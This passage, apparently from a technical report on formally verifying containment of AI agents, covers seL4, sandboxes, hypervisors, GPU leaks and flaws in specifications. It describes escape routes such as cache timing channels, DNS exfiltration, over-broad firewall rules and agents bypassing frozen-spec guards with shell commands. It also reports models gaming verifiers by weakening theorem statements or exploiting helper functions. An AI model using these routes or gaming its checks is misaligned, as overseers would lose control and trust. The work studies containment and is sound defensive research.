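Suppose a program q searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that the checker accepts. If such a certificate existed, q would find it and perform the operation, so the checker would have accepted an unsafe program. The checker never accepts unsafe programs, so no such certificate exists, and q searches forever without doing anything forbidden. This makes q a safe program that the checker can't certify. Adding rules to the checker doesn't help, because the same construction works against the new version.

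The theorem is correct and builds on classical results about the halting problem. It does not affect the byte-counting gate, which checks one request at a time with a few comparisons. Useful program checkers are also still possible, because a checker doesn't have to accept every safe program. For example, the Linux kernel's verifier for eBPF, a format for small extension programs, rejects whatever it cannot prove safe. An untrusted model might well write something like q on purpose, but the checker would reject it.

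Such a checker would refuse some harmless programs, and how many is a practical question. When Pérez-Acle tested 483,641 programs of at most four instructions, simple methods that never gave a wrong answer determined whether 98.2 percent of them were safe. Agents write far longer programs, so the share could be much lower for those. The forbidden operation must also be a specific event, so even a perfect checker would not detect the script that calculates the wrong dose.

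A time limit makes the question decidable, because the checker can run the program for that long and see what happens. Pérez-Acle proves that in the worst case, no checker that is always right can do substantially better. Running the program in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden operation is therefore simpler, and it works for every program, including q, if the sandbox is correct.

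## Proving the sandbox beneath the gate

The byte-counting gate also needs a correct sandbox. Suppose the agent writes a script that opens its own connection to a server and uploads a four-gigabyte customer database. The gate receives no request, so its total stays at zero and its theorem remains true even though the data has left the machine. The theorem limits what leaves only if all outgoing data passes through the gate, a property called complete mediation. A lower layer therefore has to prevent the agent's process from reaching the network directly or accessing the gate's memory.

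In most agent products the lower layer is Linux, with a tool such as Docker or Bubblewrap on top. Moon and Varshney point out that people audit these sandboxes but have not proved them correct. They cite Copy Fail as an example of the risk. This flaw was in the Linux kernel for nearly a decade and let an ordinary process gain extra privileges.

### Capabilities in seL4

The seL4 kernel is small enough to verify because it does little more than manage memory, schedule processor time and pass messages. Device drivers run outside it as ordinary processes. A process can act on an object only if it holds a capability for it, which is an entry in a kernel-managed table that identifies the object and what the holder may do with it. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) lists six system calls, all of which require a capability except the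 one that gives up the processor.

An engineer could set up the agent like this:

```
agent  --send-->  gate  --send-->  tool runner  --send-->  network driver
```

The agent's process holds its own memory and one capability to send messages to the gate. It cannot contact the network driver, because it holds no capability for the driver.

A capability for sending can also carry a number, called a badge. The kernel delivers the badge with each message, and the sender cannot change it. If each session has its own badge, a model cannot invent a new session identifier to get another 10,000 bytes.

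### Three theorems about the kernel

The first theorem is functional correctness. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes three versions of the kernel: an abstract specification, a more detailed one translated from a Haskell prototype, and the C program. It proves in Isabelle that each of the last two refines the one before it, and translation validation later extended the result to machine code. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, every system call finishes, and no malformed argument can subvert the kernel.

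A kernel could match its specification perfectly even if that specification let one process take over another. The second theorem, integrity, excludes this. It uses a policy, which is a graph showing what authority each part of the system has over the others. For the agent, the policy would be little more than the diagram above. In simplified form, for any kernel step from state s to state s′:

```
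if    the authority present in s is within the policy,
then  the authority present in s′ is within the policy, and
      everything that changed between s and s′ is something
      the policy lets the running process change
```

The first conclusion guarantees the condition that the next step requires, so by induction the result holds for a whole run. It holds whatever code the agent's process executes, just as the gate's theorem holds whatever text the model emits. The result also removes one of the assumptions behind the gate's theorem, that no other code can write to the gate's memory.

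The theorem requires a policy in which the untrusted process cannot control another part of the system, for instance by writing to its registers, and separate parts cannot hand each other capabilities. Without the second condition, a faulty tool runner could give the agent the runner's own network access. A user of the theorem can check both conditions on the graph without studying the kernel.

Confidentiality, the third theorem, covers what information a process can obtain, so it has to compare pairs of runs. Klein and colleagues prove that if two runs start out indistinguishable to a process but differ elsewhere, they remain indistinguishable to it after each step, apart from flows the policy permits. Ordinary refinement can lose this property, so they first removed from the specification every choice that a process could observe. They also had to change the kernel's scheduler to give each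 partition a turn in a fixed order, because a schedule that responded to one partition's activity would reveal that activity to the others.

Integrity matters more than confidentiality for the byte limit. But if the tool runner holds passwords, confidentiality matters too, because the agent should not be able to read them.

### Twenty person-years

The seL4 kernel in the 2009 proof had about 8,700 lines of C. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts 7,500 of them as verified, and the rest are boot code. The proof had 200,000 lines of Isabelle and took about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. Nine of those 20 person-years went into tools and libraries, and Klein and colleagues estimated that verifying a second kernel of this kind would take only six.

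Testing and use had uncovered 16 defects before the proof of the C code began in earnest. The proof uncovered another 144, many of them simple slips. For example, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, and most of the code checked for that value, but one place checked for zero.

The security theorems took far less effort to prove because they are stated about the abstract specification, and refinement extends them to the code. Integrity took 7.4 person-months. Confidentiality took about 41, nearly half of which went to removing observable choices from the specification and repairing older proofs.

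Changes could take a lot of work to verify, depending on how many parts of the kernel they touched. Adding one new kind of capability altered less than 5 percent of the code but broke assumptions throughout the kernel, and verifying it took about a person-year. AI-written proofs should have reduced this work since then, as the 102-day xv6 project suggests.

The kernel's record is probably the best evidence that this work is worthwhile. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, while small defects have turned up in every class of unverified code. One of these could crash the kernel on Intel processors with virtualisation switched on, a configuration that had no proof. It affected every version from 4.0.0 to 13.0.0, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025).

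Anthropic has since reported further issues to the developers. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the release that fixed them dealt with unverified configurations and with code the proofs don't cover.

### What the seL4 proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of assembly code, 1,200 lines of boot code, and the management of caches are correct, and that the hardware behaves as modeled.

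They also assume that no device misuses direct memory access (DMA), which lets a disk controller or graphics card read and write memory without going through the processor. The page tables that confine a process do not confine such a device. Many computers have a separate unit that can restrict a device's memory access, the IOMMU, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists no verified version of seL4 that covers it. Drivers for devices with DMA must therefore be trusted or verified separately.

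seL4's proof coverage also depends on the processor. By late 2026 it had all three security-relevant proofs for particular configurations on 32-bit Arm, 64-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V. On 64-bit x86, which many servers use, it had only the functional correctness proof. The version that runs one kernel across several cores has no complete proof, which is a serious restriction for a modern server.

### Proving that any program is safe to run

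The xv6 proof fills several of these gaps. Kaashoek and Zeldovich cover eight cores, the boot code and a disk controller with DMA. They also prove that the kernel stays safe whatever instructions a user program executes.

That proof is an induction over processor steps. Its invariant requires the processor to be in user mode, with page tables that map only the program's own memory, but allows any register and memory contents. The proof shows that after any instruction, either the invariant still holds or control has passed to the kernel's handler. The researchers first assumed that the processor was always awake in user mode, but the proof failed because RISC-V has an instruction that lets an ordinary program put a core to sleep. Sleeping is harmless because the next timer interrupt wakes the core, so they weakened the invariant to allow it.

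Their system includes a sandbox for unverified programs. The theorem implies that a program inside it cannot modify any files, except through files that were already open when the program started. This exception matters to agent developers because a process on an ordinary Unix system can also inherit open network connections. If the launcher leaves one open, the sandboxed program can use it to communicate outside the sandbox.

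### Isolation inside one process

A second approach, software fault isolation, confines a program without relying on the kernel's page tables. It restricts the machine code so that the program cannot form an address outside its own region. Google used this in Native Client, which ran compiled programs inside the Chrome browser, and measured an average slowdown of about 5 percent on standard benchmarks.

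x86 code is hard to check because its instructions vary in length. The five bytes B8 CD 80 00 00 load the number 32,973 into a register, but if a program jumps to the second byte, the processor reads CD 80, which is a Linux system call. Native Client therefore allows no instruction to cross a 32-byte boundary and requires the program to clear the last five bits of any computed jump address. Such a jump can land only on a boundary, where an instruction begins, so a checker that reads the code in order sees every instruction that could run.

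The sandbox's safety then depends on the checker being correct. In 2012, Greg Morrisett and colleagues built RockSalt, a replacement checker with fewer than 100 lines of C, not counting its generated tables. They proved in Rocq that if the checking algorithm accepts a program, the program stays within its code and data regions and executes no forbidden instruction. The proof relies on their model of x86, which they tested against real processors. RockSalt was faster than Google's own checker, and because it runs only once, before the program starts, it doesn't add to the 5 percent runtime overhead.

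WebAssembly has since replaced Native Client in browsers. A WebAssembly program never handles real addresses. It uses an offset i into a block of memory, and the compiler must ensure that every access stays inside:

```
address = base + i,   permitted only if i < size
```

A compiler bug could omit this check. CompCert's theorem would not rule this out, because it covers only source programs without undefined behaviour, and an attacker's program may contain it. A sandboxing compiler needs a theorem that holds for every input program. Jay Bosamiya and colleagues proved one in 2022 for vWasm, a compiler from WebAssembly to x86 written in the verification language F\*. The theorem guarantees that the compiled code can access only its own memory and can leave the sandbox only through functions the host provides, though the code might still compute the wrong answer. In the team's benchmarks, vWasm's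 output ran faster than WebAssembly interpreters but slower than code from optimising compilers, since vWasm does little optimisation.

A program could also escape the sandbox through the functions that the host provides. If a program asks to read a file into its memory, the host's code must check that the program may read that file and that the destination lies inside the sandbox. WaVe, which Evan Johnson and colleagues presented in 2023, is a verified version of this code. They used Prusti, a solver-based verifier for Rust, to prove that no request gives a program access to memory, files or network connections beyond those it was granted. WaVe's speed was competitive with unverified commercial runtimes. The proof depends on the correctness of Prusti, its solver, and a description of how the operating system responds to each call.

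These systems suit the small scripts that agents write, such as one that parses a log file. A large Python program with compiled libraries is harder to move into WebAssembly. The vWasm and WaVe proofs use different tools and definitions, so combining them into one theorem would take further work.

### Hypervisors

Companies that need to confine a whole operating system use a hypervisor, which runs several virtual machines on one computer. Each virtual machine has its own page tables, which translate a program's addresses into addresses that the guest system treats as physical. The hypervisor controls a second set, called second-stage tables, which translate these into real physical addresses. If a page of one customer's memory never appears in another customer's second-stage tables, no instruction the other customer runs can reach it.

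Ordinary hypervisors are large, so verification teams move the second-stage page tables into a small core and treat the rest as untrusted. Researchers at Columbia University did this in 2021 with KVM, the hypervisor in Linux, with little loss of speed.

Amazon uses this idea commercially in its Nitro Isolation Engine. The rest of Amazon's hypervisor runs above the engine and can reach a virtual machine's memory only through the engine's small interface. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) describes how the team wrote the engine in a restricted form of Rust and verified it in Isabelle with separation logic. The theorems, which resemble seL4's, establish that the engine meets its specification, that operations on one virtual machine leave another's private state unchanged, and that an observer learns nothing about a virtual machine except what the rules permit. The team used other tools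 to verify the locks that coordinate the engine's cores.

The engine now runs on every server Amazon rents out with Graviton5, an Arm processor. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, calls it the first formally verified cloud hypervisor, but the proofs concern only this component and do not yet cover all of it. They cover the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. Chong, Dockins and colleagues report about 330,000 lines of models and proofs in 2026, up from 260,000 in December 2025, and list the management of PCI devices and virtual interrupts as future work. The proofs also assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs.

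On such a server, a company could run an agent in one virtual machine and the gate in another. The engine's theorem would then show that the gate's memory is protected, but not that the agent's machine has no internet connection, which depends on the virtual network's settings.

### The graphics processor

None of these theorems covers the equipment that runs a large model. The model's arithmetic runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory and firmware and can directly access the main computer's memory. A privileged driver controls them. The GPU maker's libraries and a serving program run on top of the driver. The serving program, often written partly in Python, combines requests from many customers into one batch to save time. A proof that processes are isolated from each other does not show that these customers are, because one process handles all of them.

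Bugs at this level have leaked model outputs. In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. The GPUs did not clear a small, fast area of memory between programs. On an AMD card, a second program could read enough leftover data to reconstruct a language model's answer to another user. An isolation proof about the main processor would still have held despite this leak, because the proof's hardware model does not include that GPU memory.

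Verifying the whole GPU stack looks unrealistic for now, since much of it is proprietary and it changes with each generation of chips. Designers can avoid the need for that proof by treating the stack as untrusted. The model, serving program, driver and GPU then count as one component that could output any bytes, and the proof only has to show that those bytes can't reach anything except the gate. If the gate runs on the same computer, this still requires a correctly configured IOMMU to keep the GPU out of the gate's memory. The seL4 proofs do not cover the IOMMU, and the Nitro team lists PCI device management as unfinished work.

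It is simpler to run the gate on a separate computer, connected to the GPU server by one cable. DMA on the server then cannot reach the gate's memory, although the proof must still account for the gate's own network card and driver. The GPU server must have no other connection, wired or wireless. This can isolate the model from the outside world, but it does not separate customers who share the GPU.

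### Timing channels

The seL4 confidentiality theorem does not model time, so it does not rule out leaks through timing. Suppose the agent shares a processor with a cooperating process that has network access. During its turn, the agent fills the processor's cache to signal 1 or leaves it alone to signal 0. The other process then times its own memory accesses, which are slower if the agent has pushed its data out of the cache. At 100 turns a second and one bit per turn, the agent could send 10,000 bytes in about 13 minutes without making any requests to the gate.

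Clearing the caches between turns and giving each partition its own share of the cache both close part of this channel. The seL4 researchers call this time protection and have begun to verify it. Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, formalises which memory addresses the kernel touches and demonstrates a proof method on a small part of the kernel. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes the engineering alternative of limiting how far customers share critical resources.

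Software isolation is more exposed to the Spectre attacks, published in 2018, because the sandboxed program and its host share a process. These attacks exploit processors that predict the outcome of a check and keep executing before the check finishes. A program can make the processor briefly proceed as if the bounds check i < size had passed, read a secret, and leave a trace of it in the cache. The processor then discards the result of the read, so a processor model that describes only completed instructions shows no violation, even though the trace remains.

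A timing channel needs a receiver, however. If the agent has a computer to itself and its only connection leads to the gate, the remaining channel is the timing of the agent's requests. The gate can narrow that channel by releasing approved requests at fixed intervals.

### Hardware faults

The seL4 Foundation acknowledges that its proofs do not apply if a cosmic ray changes the contents of memory. Random faults are rare, and error-correcting memory repairs most of them. A designer can add protection by having the gate store its total twice and refuse every request if the copies differ.

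Untrusted software can also cause faults deliberately. In some memory chips, repeatedly reading one row flips bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. In 2015 Google researchers used it to gain control of the Linux kernel from an ordinary process, and in 2025 researchers at the University of Toronto produced such flips in the memory of an Nvidia GPU. Rowhammer could also defeat a verified kernel on a vulnerable machine, because the integrity theorem assumes that writing to one address doesn't change any other. This risk is another reason to give the gate its own computer, with memory that the model's process cannot access.

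### A correct sandbox with the wrong settings

Anthropic traced its 2026 test incidents, in which models broke into outside systems, to a misconfigured internet connection. A proof of the sandbox's code would not have revealed that error. The seL4 theorems have the same limitation, since they guarantee that the kernel enforces its configured policy, even if that policy gives the agent a capability to the network driver.

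Configurations are precise descriptions, so people can prove things about them too. For seL4, an engineer lists every object and capability in the capDL language. When the system starts, an initialiser reads this description and creates what it lists. Klein and colleagues proved that the initialiser either halts or leaves the system with exactly the objects and capabilities described. In 2014 that proof covered the initialiser's design but not its C code.

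A short program can then check the description by treating it as a graph, deleting the gate, and searching for any remaining path from the agent to the network driver. If it finds one, the configuration breaks complete mediation. This test would find a forgotten capability between the agent and the tool runner, or a page of memory that both can write to.

Networks need a similar analysis because several machines and firewalls determine where data can go. Suppose the tool runner has the address 10.0.0.5 and the agent 10.0.0.9, and a firewall applies the first rule that matches:

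```
1.  allow    10.0.0.0 to 10.0.0.15   →   any address, port 443
2.  refuse   10.0.0.9                →   any address
```

The first rule is meant for the tool runner, but its range is too wide and also covers the agent. As a result, the second rule never applies to the agent's traffic on port 443, the usual port for secure websites. A tester who tried port 80 would see the firewall refuse the connection and might conclude that the rules work.

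An analyser can turn the rules into a formula about the addresses and ports in a packet, then use a solver to search for a packet that leaves the agent's machine and reaches the internet. Here the solver would find one from 10.0.0.9 to port 443. If no such packet exists, the result covers every combination of addresses and ports. For larger networks, the formula also includes the routing tables. Amazon offers customers a tool of this kind, Reachability Analyzer, which works from the network's configuration without sending packets.

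Such an analysis can miss machines that pass information on. Many closed networks still let every computer ask a local server to look up internet names. No packet from the agent reaches the internet, but the local server forwards each lookup to outside servers, and the agent can hide data in the names it asks about. About a hundred lookups could carry 10,000 bytes. Someone has to recognize that the name server is a path to the outside and include it in the analysis as one. The analysis also covers only the recorded configuration, so it has to be repeated after every change and cannot detect an unrecorded cable.

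### A data centre built around isolation

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes applying these ideas to entire facilities that run trained models, to protect the models against the most capable state attackers. The design divides each facility into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes and formally verified protocols. Its high-security components have few features, which makes formal methods practical from the initial concept down to the circuits.

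A data diode is a link that carries data in only one direction. A common form is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a detector at the other. The detector cannot transmit, so no software proof is needed to show that the link is one-way. But the receiver also cannot confirm that a message arrived, so the sender has to repeat messages or add enough redundancy to repair errors.

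A model that answers questions needs a path in and a path out, and a diode on the outgoing path does not inspect what passes through. A slow outgoing link can still protect the model's parameters because they are so large. At four bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take about 130 days to send over a one-megabit-per-second link. Like the gate's byte limit, a slow link does little to protect small secrets.

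RAND aims to prevent theft, but much of the same separation would also help contain a model. Such centres require limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so they would poorly suit a coding agent that installs new packages and searches the web all day. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. It considers the necessary technology proven and calls for detailed design and prototypes next.

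## Checking that the proved statement is the right one

A verified gate in a correctly configured sandbox still enforces only the rule in its theorem. A proof assistant's kernel checks that the proof establishes the statement, but not that the statement is the one people needed. The statement can leave something out, be too easy to satisfy, or describe a different system from the one in use.

### Flawed rules for the gate

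Suppose the specification of `allow` had only this postcondition:

```
if allow returns 1, then the tool is read_file or search,
                         and used + n ≤ 10,000
```

The proved statement omits what happens to the running total. If the programmer forgot the line `g->used = u + n`, the proof would still succeed, but the total would stay at zero and the model could send 10,000 bytes with every request.

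Other specifications hold for programs they should rule out. The gate's final theorem limits only the requests the gate allows, so a gate that refuses everything satisfies it, though that gate is useless but harmless. An impossible precondition is more dangerous. If someone wrote "the tool is read_file and the tool is search" where they meant "or", no request would meet the condition. The triple would then be vacuously true, meaning true only because it covers no cases, even for a gate that allowed everything.

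A specification can also be sensible but describe the wrong system. The gate receives each tool as a number, say 1 for read_file and 2 for search. If the tool runner's developers later insert delete_file as number 2 and move search to 3, the gate will approve deletions wherever it used to approve searches, even though its theorem about the numbers is still true.

### Bugs in three verified systems

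Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for such mistakes in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three systems keep copies of data on several servers and had machine-checked proofs. Over more than eight months, the researchers read the code and specifications and ran the servers while a fuzzer duplicated packets and made disk operations fail. They also checked each system for the bugs they had found in the others.

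"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs in three such systems. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in specifications. None were in the protocols that the proofs covered, whereas the bug trackers of four unverified systems listed 12 protocol bugs in one year. The comparison is rough, because the unverified systems were larger and had many more users.

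One of the specification bugs was a missing requirement. A client that receives no answer resends its request, so a server has to recognise duplicates. IronFleet's server did this, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the gap and that the application could handle duplicates itself.

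The other bug was in an example program for Chapar that was supposed to check that a photo was visible whenever the post about it was. The program tested the post a second time instead of the photo, so the check could never fail.

Neither mistake made the existing servers misbehave, but the shim bugs did. Nine of the 11 caused crashes or hangs. Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. One lost packet could permanently hide an update from a server's clients. Verdi used spaces and newlines to separate commands, so a client could hide a second command inside an argument of the first. A language model could similarly hide a command in an argument it passes to a carelessly written tool runner.

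The tool bugs were in programs around the verifier. IronFleet's build program stopped reading the verifier's output before the line reporting that the solver had crashed, so it could report that any program had passed, even one that asserted a falsehood. The solver shipped with IronFleet did crash, because its libraries were incompatible.

Fonseca and colleagues attribute the good record of the proved parts to redundancy. A verified component fails only if the code has a bug and the specification or verifier has a matching gap. Unverified code has no such protection. They studied only three research prototypes, but later cases fit the same pattern.

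### Cases from 2026

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, 105 million fuzzing runs found no memory errors in the verified code of the zlib implementation. Besides the flaw in Lean's runtime, they exposed a crash in the archive reader, for which nobody had written a theorem. A 156-byte file that declared a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory. One of the project's main theorems states that decompressing compressed data returns the original, but on its own that theorem would also be true of two functions that copied their input unchanged.

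Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, reports 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries. Nine were in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) describes one of the specification errors in detail. It concerns ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging keys that should withstand quantum computers. One step multiplies a number x by 3,329, divides by 2<sup>d</sup> and rounds to the nearest whole number. With division that rounds down, this requires adding half the divisor first:

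```
correct:         (3,329·x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d
specification:   (3,329·x + 1,664)   / 2^d
```

The number 1,664 belongs in a neighbouring formula that divides by 3,329. For d = 4 and x = 0, the specification gives 104 instead of 0.

The library's Rust code had the correct formula, so a proof comparing the two should have failed. But the project's build settings accepted that proof without checking it. The same settings hid a false lemma in a file that the project's documentation listed as fully verified. The lemma stated that certain 12-bit numbers fit into one bit.

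Bhargavan (2026), one of the developers, wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that no bugs had been found in libcrux's verified code and that its repository carefully documented what was proved. Symbolic Software published its findings in response, during a bitter dispute, but the errors are easy to confirm by arithmetic. They didn't make the code compute wrong answers, but they show that nobody had completed the proofs that were supposed to rule that out.

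Bhargavan reports a more encouraging result for an older library, HACL\*, which has about 135,000 lines of generated C and assembly. In nine years of use, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. Bugs in the small unverified C files were more common than specification errors.

### Testing a specification

The simplest remedy is to run the specification. Running the ML-KEM formula on zero would have exposed the error. A postcondition like the gate's flawed one only accepts or rejects a proposed result, so its tests have to include wrong results as well as right ones. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a search for the leftmost 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. A specification that required only that the returned position contain a 20 would accept the right answer, but it would also accept the position of the last 20. Only a test with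 such a wrong answer would reveal the omission.

Mutation testing finds gaps in a specification without anyone having to think up a wrong answer first. A tool makes small changes to the program and tries to verify each changed version, called a mutant. If a mutant behaves differently and still passes, the specification permits both behaviours. Deleting `g->used = u + n` would expose the omission in the gate's specification. Fonseca and colleagues built such a tool for IronFleet and used it to rediscover the missing rule about duplicates. This took an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts, depending on which function they told the tool to change.

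A surviving mutant doesn't always indicate a dangerous gap. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) tested 492 mutants of verified AI-written programs, and the verifier rejected 396. Of the 96 survivors, 10 behaved the same as the original programs, and another 32 only rejected more inputs, which their specifications allowed. Replacing `<=` with `<` in the gate would likewise only make it reject more inputs. The final safety theorem permits this change, but the full functional specification does not, which is a good reason to prove that specification too.

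A vacuity check looks for conditions that no case satisfies. A precondition passes if at least one input satisfies it. One session in which a gate allows a request is enough to show that it doesn't refuse everything. The opposite mistake is a specification that no program can meet. This is less dangerous because every proof attempt fails, but it can waste a lot of work. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of verified software projects, used AI agents to try to prove that specifications were false or impossible to satisfy. The agents exposed 38 defects in nine of the 43 published tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of them and OpenAI's Codex found 30, so AI models can also help find specification errors.

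People can also prove that a specification has the consequences they expect. They could not derive the 10,000-byte limit for a whole session from the flawed postcondition, because it doesn't require the total to grow. Fonseca and colleagues confirmed a suspected gap by combining IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proving that a single operation could leave the counter at any value.

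A proof can compare specifications that two people wrote independently. *VeriContest* (2026) tests whether a generated precondition and a reference version imply each other, which rules out preconditions that reject valid inputs or admit invalid ones. Ye and colleagues proved that their two versions of the random-number standard were equivalent. The comparison can't reveal an error if both writers misunderstood the rule in the same way.

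None of these methods would reveal that number 2 now means delete_file, because that mistake is outside the specification. Finding it requires testing the deployed gate and tool runner together. Fonseca and colleagues' toolkit, which focuses on the boundaries of the proved code, detects 13 of the 16 bugs in their study.

Proofs about a separate model of a program need a similar test. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, recommend comparing the model with the program on generated inputs, as Cedar's developers do. In one case they describe, researchers asked Claude to model Etcd, a database that uses the Raft protocol. Claude returned essentially the specification from the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd.

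Some assumptions can also be checked while the system runs, as the model monitor does for a vehicle. Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler (2026), in *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects*, point out that when a proof's assumptions fail, its guarantee fails without warning. A separate program could count the bytes on the network connection and raise an alarm if they exceeded the gate's total.

### Specifications and proofs written by AI

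AI models now write many specifications as well as proofs. Agarwal and colleagues asked models to write specifications for 581 programming contest problems, then tested the specifications on official cases and on inputs contestants had devised to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8 percent right, and the other leading models got between 51 and 58 percent. Those results date from May 2026, and newer models may well do better. A language model judging the specifications missed 26 percent of the failures that the tests caught, so a second model's approval is weak evidence that a specification is right.

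Some failures are simple omissions. In an example from *VerusEval* (2026), a generated specification required the returned list to have the minimum length but did not require it to be one of the permitted answers.

Rewarding a model for passing a verifier also gives it an incentive to make its task easier. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* distinguishes two ways of doing this: changing the statement and assuming something the model was supposed to prove. Models can also exploit a bad specification without changing it. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), one specification included a helper function that computed the required answer, and the model returned the helper's result.

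Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which a model changed the statement. It had to formalise a deliberately false step: if 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>x+2</sup> = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, so the statement became vacuously true and therefore provable.

Added axioms, statements accepted without proof, are easier to detect. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bogus proof that Lean appeared to accept. Lean lets a proof rely on the result of compiled code and records this as an extra axiom. For one string function, the compiled code gave a different result from the mathematical definition, and this contradiction was enough to prove Fermat's theorem. The extra axiom appears when a user asks Lean to list the axioms the theorem depends on, so anyone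 who receives a proof should check that list.

Occasionally the kernel itself is wrong. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes an account of an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture about whole numbers, which exploited a kernel bug in July 2026. The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the exploit worked even with comparator, which *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) recommends for checking possibly dishonest proofs. A separately written checker, nanoda, did not have this bug. A second checker therefore makes cheating harder, but the person who found the exploit showed that one proof could use a different bug in each checker.

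### Attacking the checks

Philipp designed a system on the assumption that AI agents may cheat in any of these ways. The agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote programs that check the answers of automatic solvers, along with their specifications and proofs. Nobody read the code or the proofs, but a person reviewed about 5,100 lines of specifications. The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust.

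After the review, Philipp froze the specifications, and a script blocked the implementing agents from editing them. Another program compared a list of every axiom, unproved assumption and trusted component with the code. A separate agent repeated all the checks from a clean copy, because an agent's report about its own work did not count as evidence.

The specification of the intermediate language that Verus uses failed four of its six reviews, even though the automatic validator reported full success each time. In the fourth review, the reviewing agent built a file that two components read differently, and the system certified a false result. This is the same kind of error as the duplicate names in JSON. Philipp cautions that the reviewers and writers used models from one family, so they may miss the same errors.

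Philipp then planted defects to find out which ones would get through:

| Planted defect | Number tried | Number accepted at first |
|---|---|---|
| False proof given to a verified checker | 5 | 0 |
| Faulty translation from program to solver formula | 39 | 0 |
| Edit to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden assumption in a proof | 4 | 2 |
| Test that can never fail | 7 | 7 |
| Change to the code that prints the verdict | 3 | 3 |

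The verified checkers stopped every attack on them, but some attacks got past the ordinary scripts around them. The script that protected specifications blocked the agents' editing tools but not shell commands that changed the same files. One hidden assumption was in a type of file that the scanning program did not check. In the last row, a checker could correctly reject a proof and then print that the proof was verified. The byte-counting gate has the same weakness, because unproved code could turn a refusal from `decide` into an approval.

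After Philipp's repairs, none of the planted defects passed, but this is limited evidence because the repairs were written for those particular defects. The protective scripts still run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could probably change them with a short Python program. Keeping the specifications and checks on a separate machine that the agents cannot write to would be safer, but Philipp leaves this kind of separation to future work.

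Even a perfectly protected specification does not help if it permits the harm. For example, one of Philipp's theorems guarantees only that whatever the checker accepts is correct. Someone has to read the theorem to notice that it would still hold for a checker that rejected valid proofs on a secret signal or sent copies of its input elsewhere.

### A safety clause about an empty list

In some runs, Moon and Varshney withheld the agent's code from the model that wrote the safety property, so that the property would not merely restate the code. The model received only the agent's interface and a template for safety properties.

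Each specification had to pass three checks before the final proof. First, Dafny had to parse and type-check it. The vacuity check removed nearly all the content from the proof's invariant and lemmas, and verification had to fail. In the mutation check, a model introduced a plausible mistake into the proof, and verification again had to fail.

The barrier made little difference for the file-reading agent. The other agent answered questions from retrieved documents, and the template had no field for some of its actions. With the barrier, the model recorded those actions in a field intended for something else, so the safety rule still covered them. Without the barrier, the model left that field empty because it did not fit. The safety clause applied only to entries in that field, so with no entries it was true whatever the agent did. The specification passed all three checks, and Dafny accepted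 the final proof.

The vacuity and mutation checks had missed the problem because they tested the invariant the proof relies on, not each safety clause separately. The example involved one agent and one template, so it doesn't show how often clauses that never apply occur. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that every safety clause applies to at least one situation the system can reach. This check would take very little work for the byte-counting gate. One session in which the gate allows a 100-byte search would show that its list of allowed requests is not always empty.

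## From a proof to a certificate

A certificate is a judgement by an authorised body that a deployed system meets a standard. If a company connects an agent to its customer database, a theorem about the gate can support that judgement, but the certifier must assess the whole installation, including things that no proof assistant can examine, such as where the network cables run.

The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) calls formal methods the gold standard for high-assurance software. Certification schemes for security products and aircraft already give credit for them, within limits.

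### The Common Criteria

The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating security products. The vendor writes a security target, which lists the threats, the functions that counter them, and the assumptions about the product's environment. A licensed laboratory examines the product against this document, and a national agency issues the certificate. Certificates for two products can therefore cover very different claims, and buyers have to read the security target to find out which ones.

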